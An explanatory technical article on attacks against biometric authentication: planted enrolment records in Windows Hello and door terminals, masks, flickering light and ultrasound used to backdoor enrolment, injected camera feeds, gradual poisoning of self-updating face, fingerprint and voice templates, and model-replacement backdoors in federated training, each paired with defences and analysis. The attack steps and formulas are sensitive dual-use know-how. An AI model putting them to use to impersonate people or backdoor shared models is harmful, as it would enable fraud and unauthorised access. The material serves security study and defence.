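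ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026) announced that the BSI had published the full analysis in July 2026. The 170-page report examines a 2021 edition of Windows 10. SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026) gives the main finding that, without the isolated mode, a privileged attacker could still modify enrolment records so that a successful match pointed to a different user.

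In November 2026, Microsoft's *Expand passwordless access with confidence* announced that users will have to enter their PIN after a restart before they can use their face or fingerprint. This should make a planted template useless on a laptop stolen while switched off. The PIN requirement helps less in an office where machines stay on all day. Microsoft also announced logs that record whether a user unlocked a device with a face, fingerprint or PIN. An unlock with a planted face would appear in these logs as an ordinary face unlock, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as a sign-in while the victim was on holiday.

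David and Oßwald suggest that companies consider allowing only PINs. *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the BSI analysis also found that a long PIN can be safer than biometrics without the extra protection.

The PIN's length matters because hardware attacks can reset the count of wrong guesses on some PCs, as *Hello Again* (Seifert, 2026) describes. The attack setup, which requires physical access, found a four-digit Windows Hello PIN in 40 hours instead of 69 days. It also cut the worst-case time for a six-digit PIN protecting an encrypted disk from 19 years to 20 days. A company that switches to short PINs would be replacing an attack that needs administrator rights with one that needs the laptop and enough time to guess the PIN.

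### Records added to door terminals

A biometric door terminal often stores its own list of users and connects to a network so that staff can manage it remotely. In 2024 the security company Kaspersky reported 24 flaws in a biometric terminal from the Chinese manufacturer ZKTeco. Some let an attacker add an unauthorised person to the terminal's database by uploading data such as a photo.

The attacker can then show their own face at the door, and the terminal should recognise them about as reliably as any other enrolled user. A careful administrator might notice an added user as an extra name in the user list, but a new template under an existing employee's name leaves that list unchanged.

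### Patterns worn during enrolment

An attacker with an accomplice on the staff can plant a false template without breaking into the storage. In an attack called FIBA, the attacker designs a mask whose pattern largely determines the embedding, whoever wears it. The accomplice enrols wearing the mask, and anybody who wears it later can match the stored template. This works like the insider attacks with learned triggers, except that nobody has altered the network.

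Le Roux and colleagues built a mask that made a clean MobileFaceNet match nearly all pairs of different people. They added the mask to the pictures digitally, so a printed one would probably work less well, and a good liveness check might reject it.

Some evidence suggests that commercial systems accept covered faces at enrolment. In tests described by SC Media, somebody enrolled a facial mask in Windows Hello and later signed in with it. When a user enrolled with a scarf and glasses, the system later accepted another person. The summary gives no success rates, so it isn't clear how often this happens. Even without an attacker, a user who enrols wearing a scarf could make their own template less selective.

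### Striped light

An attacker can also tamper with a genuine enrolment through the lighting in the room. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, used LED lamps that flicker too fast for people to see. Many phone cameras read a picture one line at a time, so they record some lines while the lamp is brighter and others while it is darker, which leaves stripes across the picture.

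If the camera reads 75,000 lines a second and the lamp flickers 300 times a second, the stripes repeat every 75,000 / 300 = 250 lines. Their strength also depends on the exposure time. If each line collects light for exactly one flicker cycle, all lines receive the same amount and the stripes disappear. The attacker can choose the lamp but usually can't control the exposure time.

The device stores an embedding of the victim's face with the stripes. Later, the attacker uses the same kind of lamp to put similar stripes on their own face. If v and a are pictures of the victim and the attacker and Δ is the stripe pattern, the attack works when the embeddings f(v + Δ) and f(a + Δ) are close enough to match.

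The victim also has to be able to unlock the device in normal light, or they would enrol again. A simplified model shows why this is difficult. Suppose that each person's normal embedding has length 1, that the victim's and the attacker's embeddings are perpendicular, and that the stripes add a vector of length s that is perpendicular to both. The similarities with the striped template are:

attacker with stripes: s² / (1 + s²)

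victim in normal light: 1 / √(1 + s²)

Stronger stripes help the attacker but make it harder for the victim to get in. The range of s in which the device accepts both of them depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Attacker needs s of at least | Victim needs s of at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 3.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.53 | 1.02 |

At 0.7 no value of s works for both. Real embeddings don't add up this neatly, and the victim's pictures vary even without stripes, but the model suggests that a strict threshold is a fairly good defence. It helps less against FIBA, because the accomplice doesn't need to unlock anything without the mask.

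Li and colleagues report success rates of up to 88% in simulation and up to 40% in physical tests with the cameras of two phones. The attacker had three attempts in both cases. If the attempts were independent, 40% would correspond to about 16% per attempt. For verification, they set the threshold at a false accept rate of one in 1,000, which is 50 times Android's limit. A phone that follows that limit would probably resist the attack better. A phone that identifies faces in infrared might too, since coloured lamps may leave little trace in an infrared picture.

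Three defences against backdoors, including searching for hidden triggers and removing parts of the network, either had limited effect or made normal recognition worse. When a device keeps its original network, searching that network would miss the attack, because the pattern is in the template. Some systems retrain the network when new people register, and in those the striped pictures also become poisoned training data.

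### Inaudible sound

Voice enrolment has a similar weakness. In 2023 Li, Ze and colleagues described Tuner, an attack that plays modulated ultrasound while the victim is enrolling. People can't hear it, but a microphone distorts strong ultrasound, which adds lower frequencies to the recording, so the device builds its template from a mixture of the victim's voice and the attacker's signal.

The attacker aims for a template close enough to both the victim's and the attacker's voice embeddings for the device to accept either person, so the attacker later needs only their own voice. In the simplest case, the two embeddings are perpendicular and the template lies halfway between them, so each has a cosine similarity to the template of 1/√2, or about 0.71. A device with a threshold of 0.6 would accept both people, while one with a threshold of 0.8 would reject both.

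The attacker can't know exactly what the victim will say, when, or how loudly, so the researchers optimised the signal over many random combinations. They tested Tuner on seven speaker recognition models and found it could get past them. The attacker still needs an ultrasonic loudspeaker near the victim during enrolment, which usually takes about a minute and may happen only once.

### False camera feeds

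Software or hardware can also replace the camera's picture before the face network receives it. CyberArk's *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (2021) describes a USB device that posed as a camera and sent previously captured infrared frames of the victim. Windows accepted the frames and unlocked. Microsoft issued a mitigation in July 2021, and ERNW notes that administrators can now restrict external cameras.

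CyberArk's attack happened at sign-in and didn't change the template. Using the same kind of feed at enrolment would have a longer-lasting effect, particularly when a bank's app asks a new customer for a selfie. If the app keeps the false face as its reference, the attacker has created a template under someone else's name. They then have to inject the same face each time they sign in, unless they enrolled their own.

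Attackers have tools for this on phones. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) reports on software that presents fake photos and videos as a live camera feed during identity checks. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) summarises eight months of research by Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo on eight Android finance apps and five biometric authentication software kits. All 13 could be bypassed in at least one way.

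That result shows how widespread the weakness is but not how often a given attempt succeeds. The phone's own face unlock may not be equally exposed, since a bank's app may take its pictures from the ordinary camera software instead of the protected biometric pipeline.

### Safeguards at enrolment

A supervisor can make FIBA much harder by asking people to take off masks and glasses and checking that the person enrolling is the one named on the record. A supervisor can't see the flicker or hear the ultrasound, so they should also look at the captured picture, where strong stripes ought to be visible. Enrolling people in a room the attacker couldn't have prepared, or taking a second sample elsewhere, would also help. In the simplified model of the stripes, a template with s = 1.22 scores only 0.63 against a normal picture of the same person, so a low score against the second sample is a good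 reason to restart the enrolment.

Most phones rely on a passcode rather than a supervisor to control enrolment. The passcode stops somebody who borrows an unlocked phone from adding a template, but not a partner who knows the code. It also doesn't stop an attacker who writes a template directly into storage.

A message that a new face was added is most useful if it also covers replacements and goes to another device or an email address that the attacker doesn't control. But notifying the user has the same gap, because the enrolment software can't report a change it didn't make. David and Oßwald therefore advise companies to monitor the database itself and raise an alarm if anything except the Windows biometric service opens or modifies it. An administrator may be able to switch off that monitoring on the machine, so the alarm should go somewhere else immediately. David and Oßwald also advise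 having only one user per computer, which prevents an attacker from swapping two templates but not from planting a new one.

A device can also tie each template to its account and sensor with a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can calculate without a secret key K:

tag = MAC(K; template, account, sensor, counter)

If an attacker moves the template to another account or machine, the tag no longer matches and the device rejects it. The counter is meant to stop the attacker from restoring an old record, such as a former employee's. Both protections depend on storing K where an administrator can't read it. Otherwise, the administrator can calculate a new tag, just as they can recalculate the hash in Windows. The counter needs protection too, since Seifert's attacks rolled back stored state that counters in the memory chip were supposed to protect.

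ERNW doesn't think storing the templates in the TPM, or encrypting them with a TPM key, would help much. The computer would still have to obtain the templates without a secret from the user, so an administrator could do the same. ERNW thinks the only real solution is to make the key depend on the biometric sample, much as it depends on the PIN when a user signs in with one.

This is hard because two samples of the same face are never identical. One approach, called fuzzy commitment, uses an error-correcting code. Suppose the secret is a single bit, 1, which the device encodes as 111, and the owner's face gives the bits 010. The device stores only the combination of the two, in which each bit is 1 where they differ:

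111 ⊕ 010 = 101

A new sample from the owner gives 011, with one bit wrong. Combining it with the stored value gives 101 ⊕ 011 = 110, and a majority vote recovers the 1. An attacker whose face gives 101 gets 000 and recovers 0. A real system would use a much longer secret to encrypt the sign-in key.

An attacker could still overwrite the stored value with one made from their own face, but the new value would release a different secret, which couldn't decrypt the victim's key. The attacker would gain no access, though the victim would be locked out. An administrator might be able to capture the victim's secret the next time the victim signs in.

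Biometric keys are also easier to guess than they look. If one stranger in 50,000 matches, an attacker who copies the stored value can test a large collection of faces on another computer, with no limit on attempts, and find a match after about 50,000 tries on average, roughly as many as it takes to guess a five-digit PIN. ERNW adds that the change would require a massive overhaul of the Windows design, so companies will probably rely on isolating the templates for some time.

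## Gradual corruption through automatic template updates

Many devices add samples from everyday use to the owner's biometric template, so an attacker who can't write to a phone's storage and wasn't there at enrolment may still be able to change the template. Devices make these updates because the original template describes how the owner looked or sounded at enrolment. The owner may later grow a beard, buy glasses or age, and lighting varies. These differences move new embeddings away from the stored ones, so a device that never updated its template would reject its owner more often. Enrolling again every few months would also solve the problem, but few people would do it.

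A device often has no evidence that a new sample comes from the owner except that it matches the current template. If the device accepts a slightly wrong sample, the template shifts, and the device will then accept a sample that is a little more wrong. An attacker can repeat this until the device accepts their face.

### How phones and laptops update templates now

According to Apple, an iPhone adds to its face data in two situations. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new representation if its quality is good enough, use it for a limited number of further matches and then discard it. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user enters the passcode straight away, the phone captures the face again and adds the result to the enrolled data. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or once the user stops matching against it. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*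 lists make-up and a growing beard as changes the phone adapts to automatically. After a bigger change, such as shaving off a full beard, the phone asks for the passcode before updating.

The passcode rule stops strangers, but it might not stop a relative who looks like the owner and knows the passcode. If a brother, for example, narrowly failed a match and then entered the passcode, the phone could add his face to its stored data. He can already unlock the phone with the passcode, but he might also gain access to apps that use face recognition. Apple doesn't say how close a failed match has to be, so it isn't clear how many relatives could do this.

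Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* says that the phone automatically updates its face model with images from face unlocks, so that it recognises the owner in more situations. The page doesn't say which images qualify or how long their effect lasts. Other Android phones may follow different rules. The Android Open Source Project's *Face authentication HIDL*, which describes the face system introduced with Android 10, leaves the matching software to each manufacturer and provides no reference version. The interface has commands for enrolling, removing and authenticating a face but none for updating one, so any updating happens inside the manufacturer's code.

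Windows Hello lets the user decide when to update the template. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* tells people whose appearance has changed to choose "Improve recognition", which scans the face again and adds another template. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Windows asks for the PIN or password first. Someone with only temporary access to the laptop therefore can't change the template this way.

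### How far an averaged template can drift

The simplest updating system stores the average of n embeddings, called the centre, c. It accepts a new sample x if the distance between x and c is at most r. If x and c both have length 1, this is equivalent to a threshold on cosine similarity, because the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 · cos(x, c).

Suppose the device keeps every accepted sample. After the k-th poison sample it holds n + k samples, and the new centre is

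c′ = c + (x − c) / (n + k)

Since x can be at most r away from c, the centre moves by at most r / (n + k). The attacker makes the fastest progress by placing each sample at the very edge of the accepted region, on the line towards their own face. After i such samples, the centre has moved by

r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)]

Each step is smaller than the one before, because the new sample has to outweigh more old ones.

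A device can also keep the number of samples fixed at n, so that each new sample replaces an average one. Each new sample then moves the centre by r / n, and i samples move it by r · i / n.

The attacker doesn't have to move the centre all the way to their own face. They only have to bring it within r. An attacker at a distance of 1.4 from the original centre needs a shift of 0.4 if r is 1. With ten enrolled samples, the numbers are:

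| Attacker's distance from the original centre | Shift needed | Poison samples, all samples kept | Poison samples, fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 201 | 30 |

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved general versions of both results. They studied systems that learn what normal web traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything too far from the average, but the mathematics is the same. When the system keeps all samples, the shift D, measured in multiples of r, is at most ln(1 + i/n). The attacker therefore needs at least

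i = n · (e^D − 1)

samples. For a shift of 2 with n = 10, this gives 64, a little below the exact 68. The number grows exponentially with the distance, whereas with a fixed size it grows only in proportion.

Keeping every sample is safer, but it partly defeats the purpose of updating, because a new beard hardly changes a template built from a thousand old samples. A fixed-size template adapts more closely to changes in its owner's appearance, but this also makes it easier for an attacker to shift. Kloft and Laskov suggest keeping a large fixed number of samples as a compromise.

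When the system drops a stored sample to make room for a new one, the attacker makes about the same steady progress whether it drops the oldest or a random one. Dropping the sample most similar to the new one preserves variety, but in the paper's simulations with 100 stored samples, the attack still advanced at a constant rate. With high-dimensional embeddings, it advanced even faster than when the system replaced an average sample.

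All these counts assume that only the attacker supplies updates. If the owner keeps using the device, honest samples pull the centre back. For a template of fixed size, Kloft and Laskov show that an attacker who supplies a share ν of the updates can expect a shift of at most

r · ν / (1 − ν)

however long they continue. A colleague who supplies one update in 20 can move the centre by only about 0.05r. To reach 0.4r, the attacker has to supply 29% of the updates, and to reach 2r, two thirds.

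This strong guarantee depends on the two kinds of samples arriving mixed together. Someone who borrows a phone for an evening supplies every update that evening and may finish the attack before the owner next unlocks the phone. The owner's later updates then gradually undo the damage. With n = 10, each update from the owner removes about a tenth of the remaining shift, so seven of them roughly halve it. An attacker who wants lasting access has to shift the template well past the minimum needed to unlock the phone or repeat the attack regularly.

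### The first attacks on face templates

*Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) applied an earlier version of this analysis to face recognition. The system used principal component analysis, an older technique that describes each face by how it differs from the average face along a few main directions. It stored the average of ten pictures per person. The attacker would print a series of computed faces and hold them up to the camera, starting with one close to the victim's face and ending with the attacker's own.

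The researchers simulated this with webcam pictures of 40 people, for all 1,560 combinations of attacker and victim. With a fixed-size template, most attacks completely replaced the victim's template within 10 to 20 samples. After only five samples, the system accepted the attacker's ordinary face 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1%, and still recognised the victim almost as well as before. After ten, it accepted the attacker nearly half the time for most victims, but by then many victims would have noticed that the system was failing to recognise them.

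Keeping all the samples slowed the attack considerably, but the attacker's chances of success still rose within the first few attempts. Enrolling five pictures instead of ten halved the number of poison samples needed, as the formulas predict.

As a safeguard, the system already set a stricter threshold for updating the template than for letting someone in. For most people, no genuine picture ever met the stricter threshold, but the attack still worked. Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the template and both thresholds exactly and could place every sample just inside the limit. The recognition system was also poor by modern standards, and recognised several people less than half the time before any attack.

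A follow-up by the same team, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013), showed that the attack also worked with several stored templates per person, with other matching methods and with a less knowledgeable attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues point out two remaining difficulties for the attacker. The attacker's picture of the victim was the best match among all the test pictures, and a real attacker would need a large collection to find one as good. The attack also made the system reject the victim, with false rejects passing 40% after five poison samples and 90% after ten, enough to make a victim enrol again.

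### Poisoning a deep network's template

Lovisotto and colleagues designed their 2020 attack around these problems. Their attacker can hold the phone and show things to its camera, but can't feed in digital images, wasn't present at enrolment and has never seen the stored template. The attacker has one photo of the victim, which can be any the system would accept. In the main scenario, the attacker also knows the face network, the matching rule and the threshold. The attacker wants the phone to accept their bare face while still accepting the owner's, and to have as few attempts rejected as possible.

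The disguise is a pair of glasses with coloured frames, which cover about 8.6% of the picture. A program searches for colours that move the attacker's embedding towards that of the victim's photo. It optimises the frames over many photos of the attacker, so that they don't depend on one exact pose, and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The search produces designs ranging from frames that hardly affect the attacker's embedding to frames that bring it close to the victim's. The attacker uses the intermediate designs in turn, beginning with one that is close enough to the victim for the phone to accept. Each acceptance brings the template closer to the attacker.

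Without knowing the template, the attacker can't be sure which design will pass. Lovisotto and colleagues estimated this from ten other pairs of people, assuming that a good network spaces everyone out in much the same way. The system accepted between 79% and 83% of the samples chosen this way, depending on the network. About two attempts in ten would therefore fail, and an iPhone requires the passcode after five failures, so the attacker would have some room for error.

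The test used 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from VGGFace2, a public photo collection. Each victim enrolled ten pictures. The researchers tried three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) and three matching rules. The centroid rule measures the distance from the average of the stored samples, and the nearest-sample rule measures it from the closest one. The third rule, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around the stored samples. Each rule either weighted all samples equally or gave recent ones more weight. The attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses.

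For FaceNet, the success rates were as follows, with rejected attempts included in the count:

| Matching rule | Weights | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | Equal | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Centroid | Recent samples count more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Nearest sample | Equal | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Nearest sample | Recent samples count more | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | Equal | 6% | 35% | 81% |
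| Support vector machine | Recent samples count more | 10% | 49% | 73% |

The other two networks were no safer. With the centroid rule and equal weights, ten injections succeeded 85% of the time on VGG16 and 97% on ResNet-50.

The drift formula explains most of the gap between the first and third rows. FaceNet's threshold for the centroid rule was a distance of 0.959. Two unrelated embeddings of length 1 are nearly perpendicular, so they are about 1.41 apart. The attacker therefore needs a shift of roughly (1.41 − 0.96) / 0.96 = 0.47 times the radius, which takes seven perfectly placed samples if the system keeps every sample. This estimate is consistent with the attack mostly failing after three injections and mostly succeeding after ten.

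The nearest-sample rule has no average for the attacker to shift, so one well-placed sample can be enough. The threshold was 0.901, so a poison sample 0.9 away from an enrolled one makes everything within 0.9 of itself acceptable, and the attacker starts only 1.41 away. Designers like the rule because it works well for an owner who looks very different with and without glasses, but it gives one false sample as much weight as ten genuine ones.

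The owners would have noticed very little, since false rejects hardly changed during the attack and the system accepted slightly more strangers only with the support vector machine. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2013 results mainly to their system enrolling ten pictures instead of five and keeping all old samples.

### How much of this carries over to a real phone

The researchers tested the glasses only digitally, pasting the frames onto photographs and injecting the results in software. Earlier work had shown that printed frames can fool a face recogniser, but Lovisotto and colleagues say that poisoning needs finer control than ordinary impersonation. The embedding has to land inside a particular zone, and a change of light may push it out. A real attacker would also need a new pair of frames for nearly every injection. The sticky-note trigger described earlier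 illustrates how unreliable physical attacks can be, since it worked about 20% of the time when the day changed. The frames' colours may also make little difference to an infrared camera.

The thresholds were also lenient. They were set at the equal error rate, which was between 0.9% and 3.0% depending on the network and the rule, while Android allows one false accept in 50,000. If a stricter threshold reduced the radius in the FaceNet calculation from 0.96 to 0.8, the centroid attack would take 13 perfect samples instead of seven. A single perfect sample would still defeat the nearest-sample rule, because 1.41 is less than twice 0.8.

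In the simulation, every accepted sample stayed in the template permanently, and the owner didn't use the phone during the attack. If the owner did use it, the attacker's access could be short-lived. Seven ideal samples shift the centroid by 0.51 radii, and two honest updates would bring that back below the 0.47 the attacker needs. The attacker's own unlocks would move the centroid back toward the attacker, since the phone learns from those as well. Under the nearest-sample rule, honest updates don't remove the poisoned samples. Apple's policy is less favourable to the attacker than the simulated one, because Face ID discards additions after a limited number of matches. An attacker who used the phone often might renew them, but no published experiment has tested this.

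The attack is far weaker against an unknown network. When Lovisotto and colleagues designed the glasses on one network and used them on another, about 15% of attacks succeeded within ten injections, with rates from 5% to 30% depending on the pair of networks and the matching rule. Nearly all the failures happened at the start: in 85% of cases the system never accepted a poison sample, and in only 2% did it accept one before the attacker ran out of attempts. A phone that limits failed matches would soon require a passcode from most of these attackers.

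Even the 15% figure depends on some access to the target. The researchers always used the system under attack to fit their estimate of which samples it would accept. An attacker could do that with a second phone of the same model, by enrolling friends and counting rejections, but this takes more work than the term "unknown network" suggests.

### Fingerprints, voices and typing

Touch ID also adds to its stored map as the owner uses it, and research suggests that updating fingerprint templates can be dangerous too. In *LOPA*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) attacked a self-updating fingerprint system by making small linear changes to the victim's minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. The system accepted the altered prints and updated its template with them until it no longer recognised the real finger. The average acceptance rate for the rightful fingers dropped by 42.86%.

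This attack locks the owner out but doesn't let anyone else in. The attacker also starts from the victim's template, which a phone normally keeps in protected hardware. Someone with a copy could probably do more damage by making a fake finger. The result still shows that a fingerprint matcher can drift far enough to reject its owner even though every update looked acceptable.

Voice profiles can become corrupted without an attacker. Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri*, published in 2018, describes how an iPhone learned to wake only for its owner's voice. The user spoke five phrases at enrolment, and the phone stored an embedding of each. It compared every later "Hey Siri" with all the stored embeddings by cosine similarity and woke if the average score was high enough. It then added the new embedding to the profile, until there were 40. Apple warned that if enough impostors' embeddings were added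 early, the profile could start to reject the owner, accept other people or both.

An example shows why the early samples matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and another member of the household scores 0.4 against the owner's embeddings and 0.9 against their own. That person gets in reliably once their embeddings make up 40% of the profile. If the profile starts with five enrolled phrases, four false additions are enough. If the owner has already filled 30 of the 40 places, the other person can fill only the remaining quarter, which gives them an average score of 0.53.

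In Apple's tests, the complete system accepted about 3% of impostors' attempts, and it presumably accepted people with similar voices more often. A user's brother might therefore accidentally add a few embeddings to the profile. The profile stopped growing at 40 embeddings, which prevented later impostors from adding to it but left any earlier false embeddings in place. The phone also stored the recordings and could rebuild the profile from them when Apple improved the network, so a false sample could carry over to the new profile. The harm was limited because the feature woke an assistant and didn't unlock the phone.

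Behavioural biometrics need updates most, because people's habits change faster than their faces. For example, some systems recognise users by their typing rhythm, and people type a new password more smoothly after a few weeks. *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2013) describes an earlier experiment with the "frog-boiling" attack, in which a program generates key presses that resemble the victim's and slowly changes their timing towards somebody else's. The tested systems' equal error rates rose from 9.9–18.9% to 19.1–63.6%, where 50% is equivalent to random guessing. Giot and colleagues consider these results too pessimistic, since the systems learned from every attempt they accepted. The attack is easier to carry out than the one with glasses, because software can control the timing of a key press almost exactly.

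### Making updates harder to abuse

The most direct remedy is to require stronger evidence of identity before updating the template. Windows Hello requires the PIN, and Face ID requires the passcode for large changes. This stops everyone who doesn't know the code, but it interrupts the owner.

A stricter threshold for updates requires no effort from the owner but limits what the device can learn. Giot and colleagues measured this trade-off using data from 51 people who each typed the same password 400 times over eight sessions. They mixed in other people's attempts at the password but no crafted samples. With a permissive threshold, and with impostors making up half of the attempts or fewer, the system added less than 10% of the impostors' samples to the templates and left out less than 26% of the genuine ones. With a strict threshold, it added about 0.1% of the impostors' samples but left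 out more than 84% of the genuine ones. The strict system was still slightly more accurate than one that never updated.

In the attacks on averaged templates, each poison sample only has to be close to the current centre, which earlier samples have already moved. A device could instead require every update to be close to the centre from the original enrolment, so that neither the poison samples nor the average could go beyond a fixed distance from it. In the idealised FaceNet case, the attack would then need ten samples instead of seven if the update radius equals the unlocking radius, and about 190 if it is half the unlocking radius. The drawback is that the device would have to ask for the passcode when the owner's appearance really does change a lot.

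Other defences track how the template moves. One earlier proposal draws a sphere around the current template and restores the old centre if a series of updates quickly moves the template outside it. Lovisotto and colleagues object that the legitimate user's updates can also do this. In their data, pictures of one man taken when he had a moustache formed a separate cluster from his other pictures, and the sphere would have kept them out of his template.

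Kloft and Laskov suggest monitoring false alarms, which for a phone means rejections of the rightful owner. If they exceed a share α, the system returns to a safe earlier state. With fixed-size templates and mixed samples, the expected shift then stays below

r · [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For an attacker who supplies 5% of the updates and a 1% limit on rejections, this comes to about 0.06r. The method suits a network operator, who has plenty of traffic known to be harmless. A phone has no separate set of pictures known to show its owner, and it has no way to determine whether a person it rejected was the owner or a thief. The glasses attack also caused hardly any extra rejections, so this alarm would probably not have gone off.

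### Comparing the directions of updates

Lovisotto and colleagues propose a test based on direction. A poisoning attack has to keep pulling the template towards one particular face, while the owner's samples scatter around the centre. If c is the centre and x₁ and x₂ are two successive updates, their directions are Δ₁ = c − x₁ and Δ₂ = c − x₂, and the device computes

cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (|Δ₁| · |Δ₂|)

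A cosine close to 1 means that both updates move the centre in the same direction. With the centre at (0, 0), two poison samples at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a cosine of 0.99, while two honest samples at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.3) give 0.

The difficulty is that some honest changes have a direction too. Someone who starts wearing sunglasses produces one sample after another on the same side of the centre. To measure this, the researchers sorted about 1.1 million honest updates by what had changed and compared them with the poison sequences. The equal error rates, at which the test flags honest pairs as often as it misses poisoned ones, were:

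| What varied between honest samples | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Angle of the head | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All of these | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

With the threshold set this way, the test caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection, when the system still accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time. The miss rate of 5% to 8% covers every pair of successive poison samples in an attack, while the 99% covers only the first pair, so later pairs were presumably harder to recognise.

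False alarms matter more to the owner. Out of 100 genuine updates on FaceNet, the test would flag about eight, or about 14 if the owner kept changing glasses. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the phone does next. If it drops the flagged update, it learns a little more slowly and the owner never finds out. If it returns to the original enrolment after every alarm, then about once every 13 updates it loses everything it has learned, and there is little point in updating. Asking for the passcode before keeping a flagged update seems a reasonable compromise.

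A manufacturer would also have to set the threshold on its own network. A threshold chosen on FaceNet worked about equally well on ResNet-50, but one chosen on VGG16 gave error rates of up to 27% on ResNet-50.

The published test doesn't include an attacker who knows about the defence. Since the method compares only successive updates, such an attacker could inject one sample, give the phone back and wait for the owner to unlock it before trying again, so that each poison sample is compared only with honest ones. Comparing every update with the last ten would close this gap, but it would also give honest updates many more chances to be flagged by mistake.

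An owner who suspects that a template is corrupted can delete it and enroll again. Resetting Face ID discards both the enrolled data and any later additions, and a Pixel owner can delete the face model and create a new one. In Windows Hello, removing the face and scanning it again keeps only the new scan. Microsoft explains that "Improve recognition" instead adds a template to the existing ones, so a false one would remain.

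## Poisoned contributions to federated training

In federated learning, a single device that sends false results to the server can change the shared network on all the other devices, whereas a corrupted template lets an attacker into only one phone.

### One training round

The server picks n devices at random and sends them the current model, whose weights are G. Each device trains its copy for a few passes over its own samples, which produces slightly different weights Lᵢ. It keeps the samples and returns only the difference uᵢ = Lᵢ − G, called its update. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

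G′ = G + (η / n) · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The server's learning rate, η, controls how much the model's weights change each round. Suppose η = 1, one weight is 0.50, and three devices change it to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.48. Their updates are 0.02, 0.03 and −0.02, which average 0.01, so the new weight is 0.51. The server then starts the next round with a new random selection of devices.

The original version of this method, federated averaging, gives more weight to devices with more samples, so a dishonest device can gain influence by overstating how many it has. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on federated learning, weights every device equally.

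### Federated faces and voices

The best-documented deployments of federated training don't clearly involve recognising people. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Siri project as personalisation. Neither description makes clear whether Apple also used federated training for its speaker-recognition network. Apple's account of Face ID mentions pictures from studies with consenting participants, which suggests that Face ID was trained centrally.

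Federated face recognition is mainly a research subject. FedFace (2021) trains a face network on devices that each hold pictures of one person. Later work includes *Robust Smart Home Face Recognition under Starving Federated Data* (2022) and a system by Niu and Deng, which *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) cites.

Federated training is poorly suited to faces and voices because a phone mostly has samples of its owner. The phone can train a face network to place those samples close together, but it has no other faces to separate them from. The easiest way to reduce the loss is then to map every face to the same place, so the server needs another way to make the network separate different people.

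Honest updates also differ widely, since each phone adapts the network to a different face, camera and set of rooms. Many checks for poisoning look for an update that is unlike the others, but here such a difference is weak evidence of an attack.

### Replacing the model in a single round

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, showed that one participant can replace the shared model with a model of their own. Let X be the weights the attacker wants everyone to have. The attacker multiplies the deviation from the current model by n/η before sending it:

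u = (n / η) · (X − G)

The server's averaging multiplies this by η/n, which cancels the attacker's factor:

G′ = G + (X − G) + (η / n) · (sum of the honest updates)  
G′ = X + (η / n) · (sum of the honest updates)

With 100 devices and η = 1, the factor is 100. If a weight is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.53, they send a change of 3 instead of 0.03, and the server's division by 100 reduces this to 0.03. The server also includes the honest devices' updates, but near the end of training these tend to be small and to cancel out, so the resulting model is very close to X. Participants don't usually know n or η, but an attacker can estimate the factor by experiment.

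X can be any network of the right shape. It could contain a trigger backdoor or the last-layer edit that makes two chosen people match, though none of the federated experiments described here included that edit.

In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed eight compromised participants for their backdoor to work half the time. Attackers who poisoned their training data without altering the resulting model updates needed 400.

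### What a size limit leaves to the attacker

The obvious countermeasure is to limit the length of each update. If an update u is longer than a limit τ, the server shortens it without changing its direction:

u′ = u · min(1, τ / |u|)

The server can limit the length of each device's update, which is called clipping or norm-bounding. Suppose the limit is 1, the server averages updates from 100 devices, and the attacker's target model, X, is a distance of 1 from the current model. The attacker would like to send an update of length 100 to offset the averaging, but the server cuts it to 1 and then divides by 100. The attacker's update therefore moves the model only one hundredth of the way to X.

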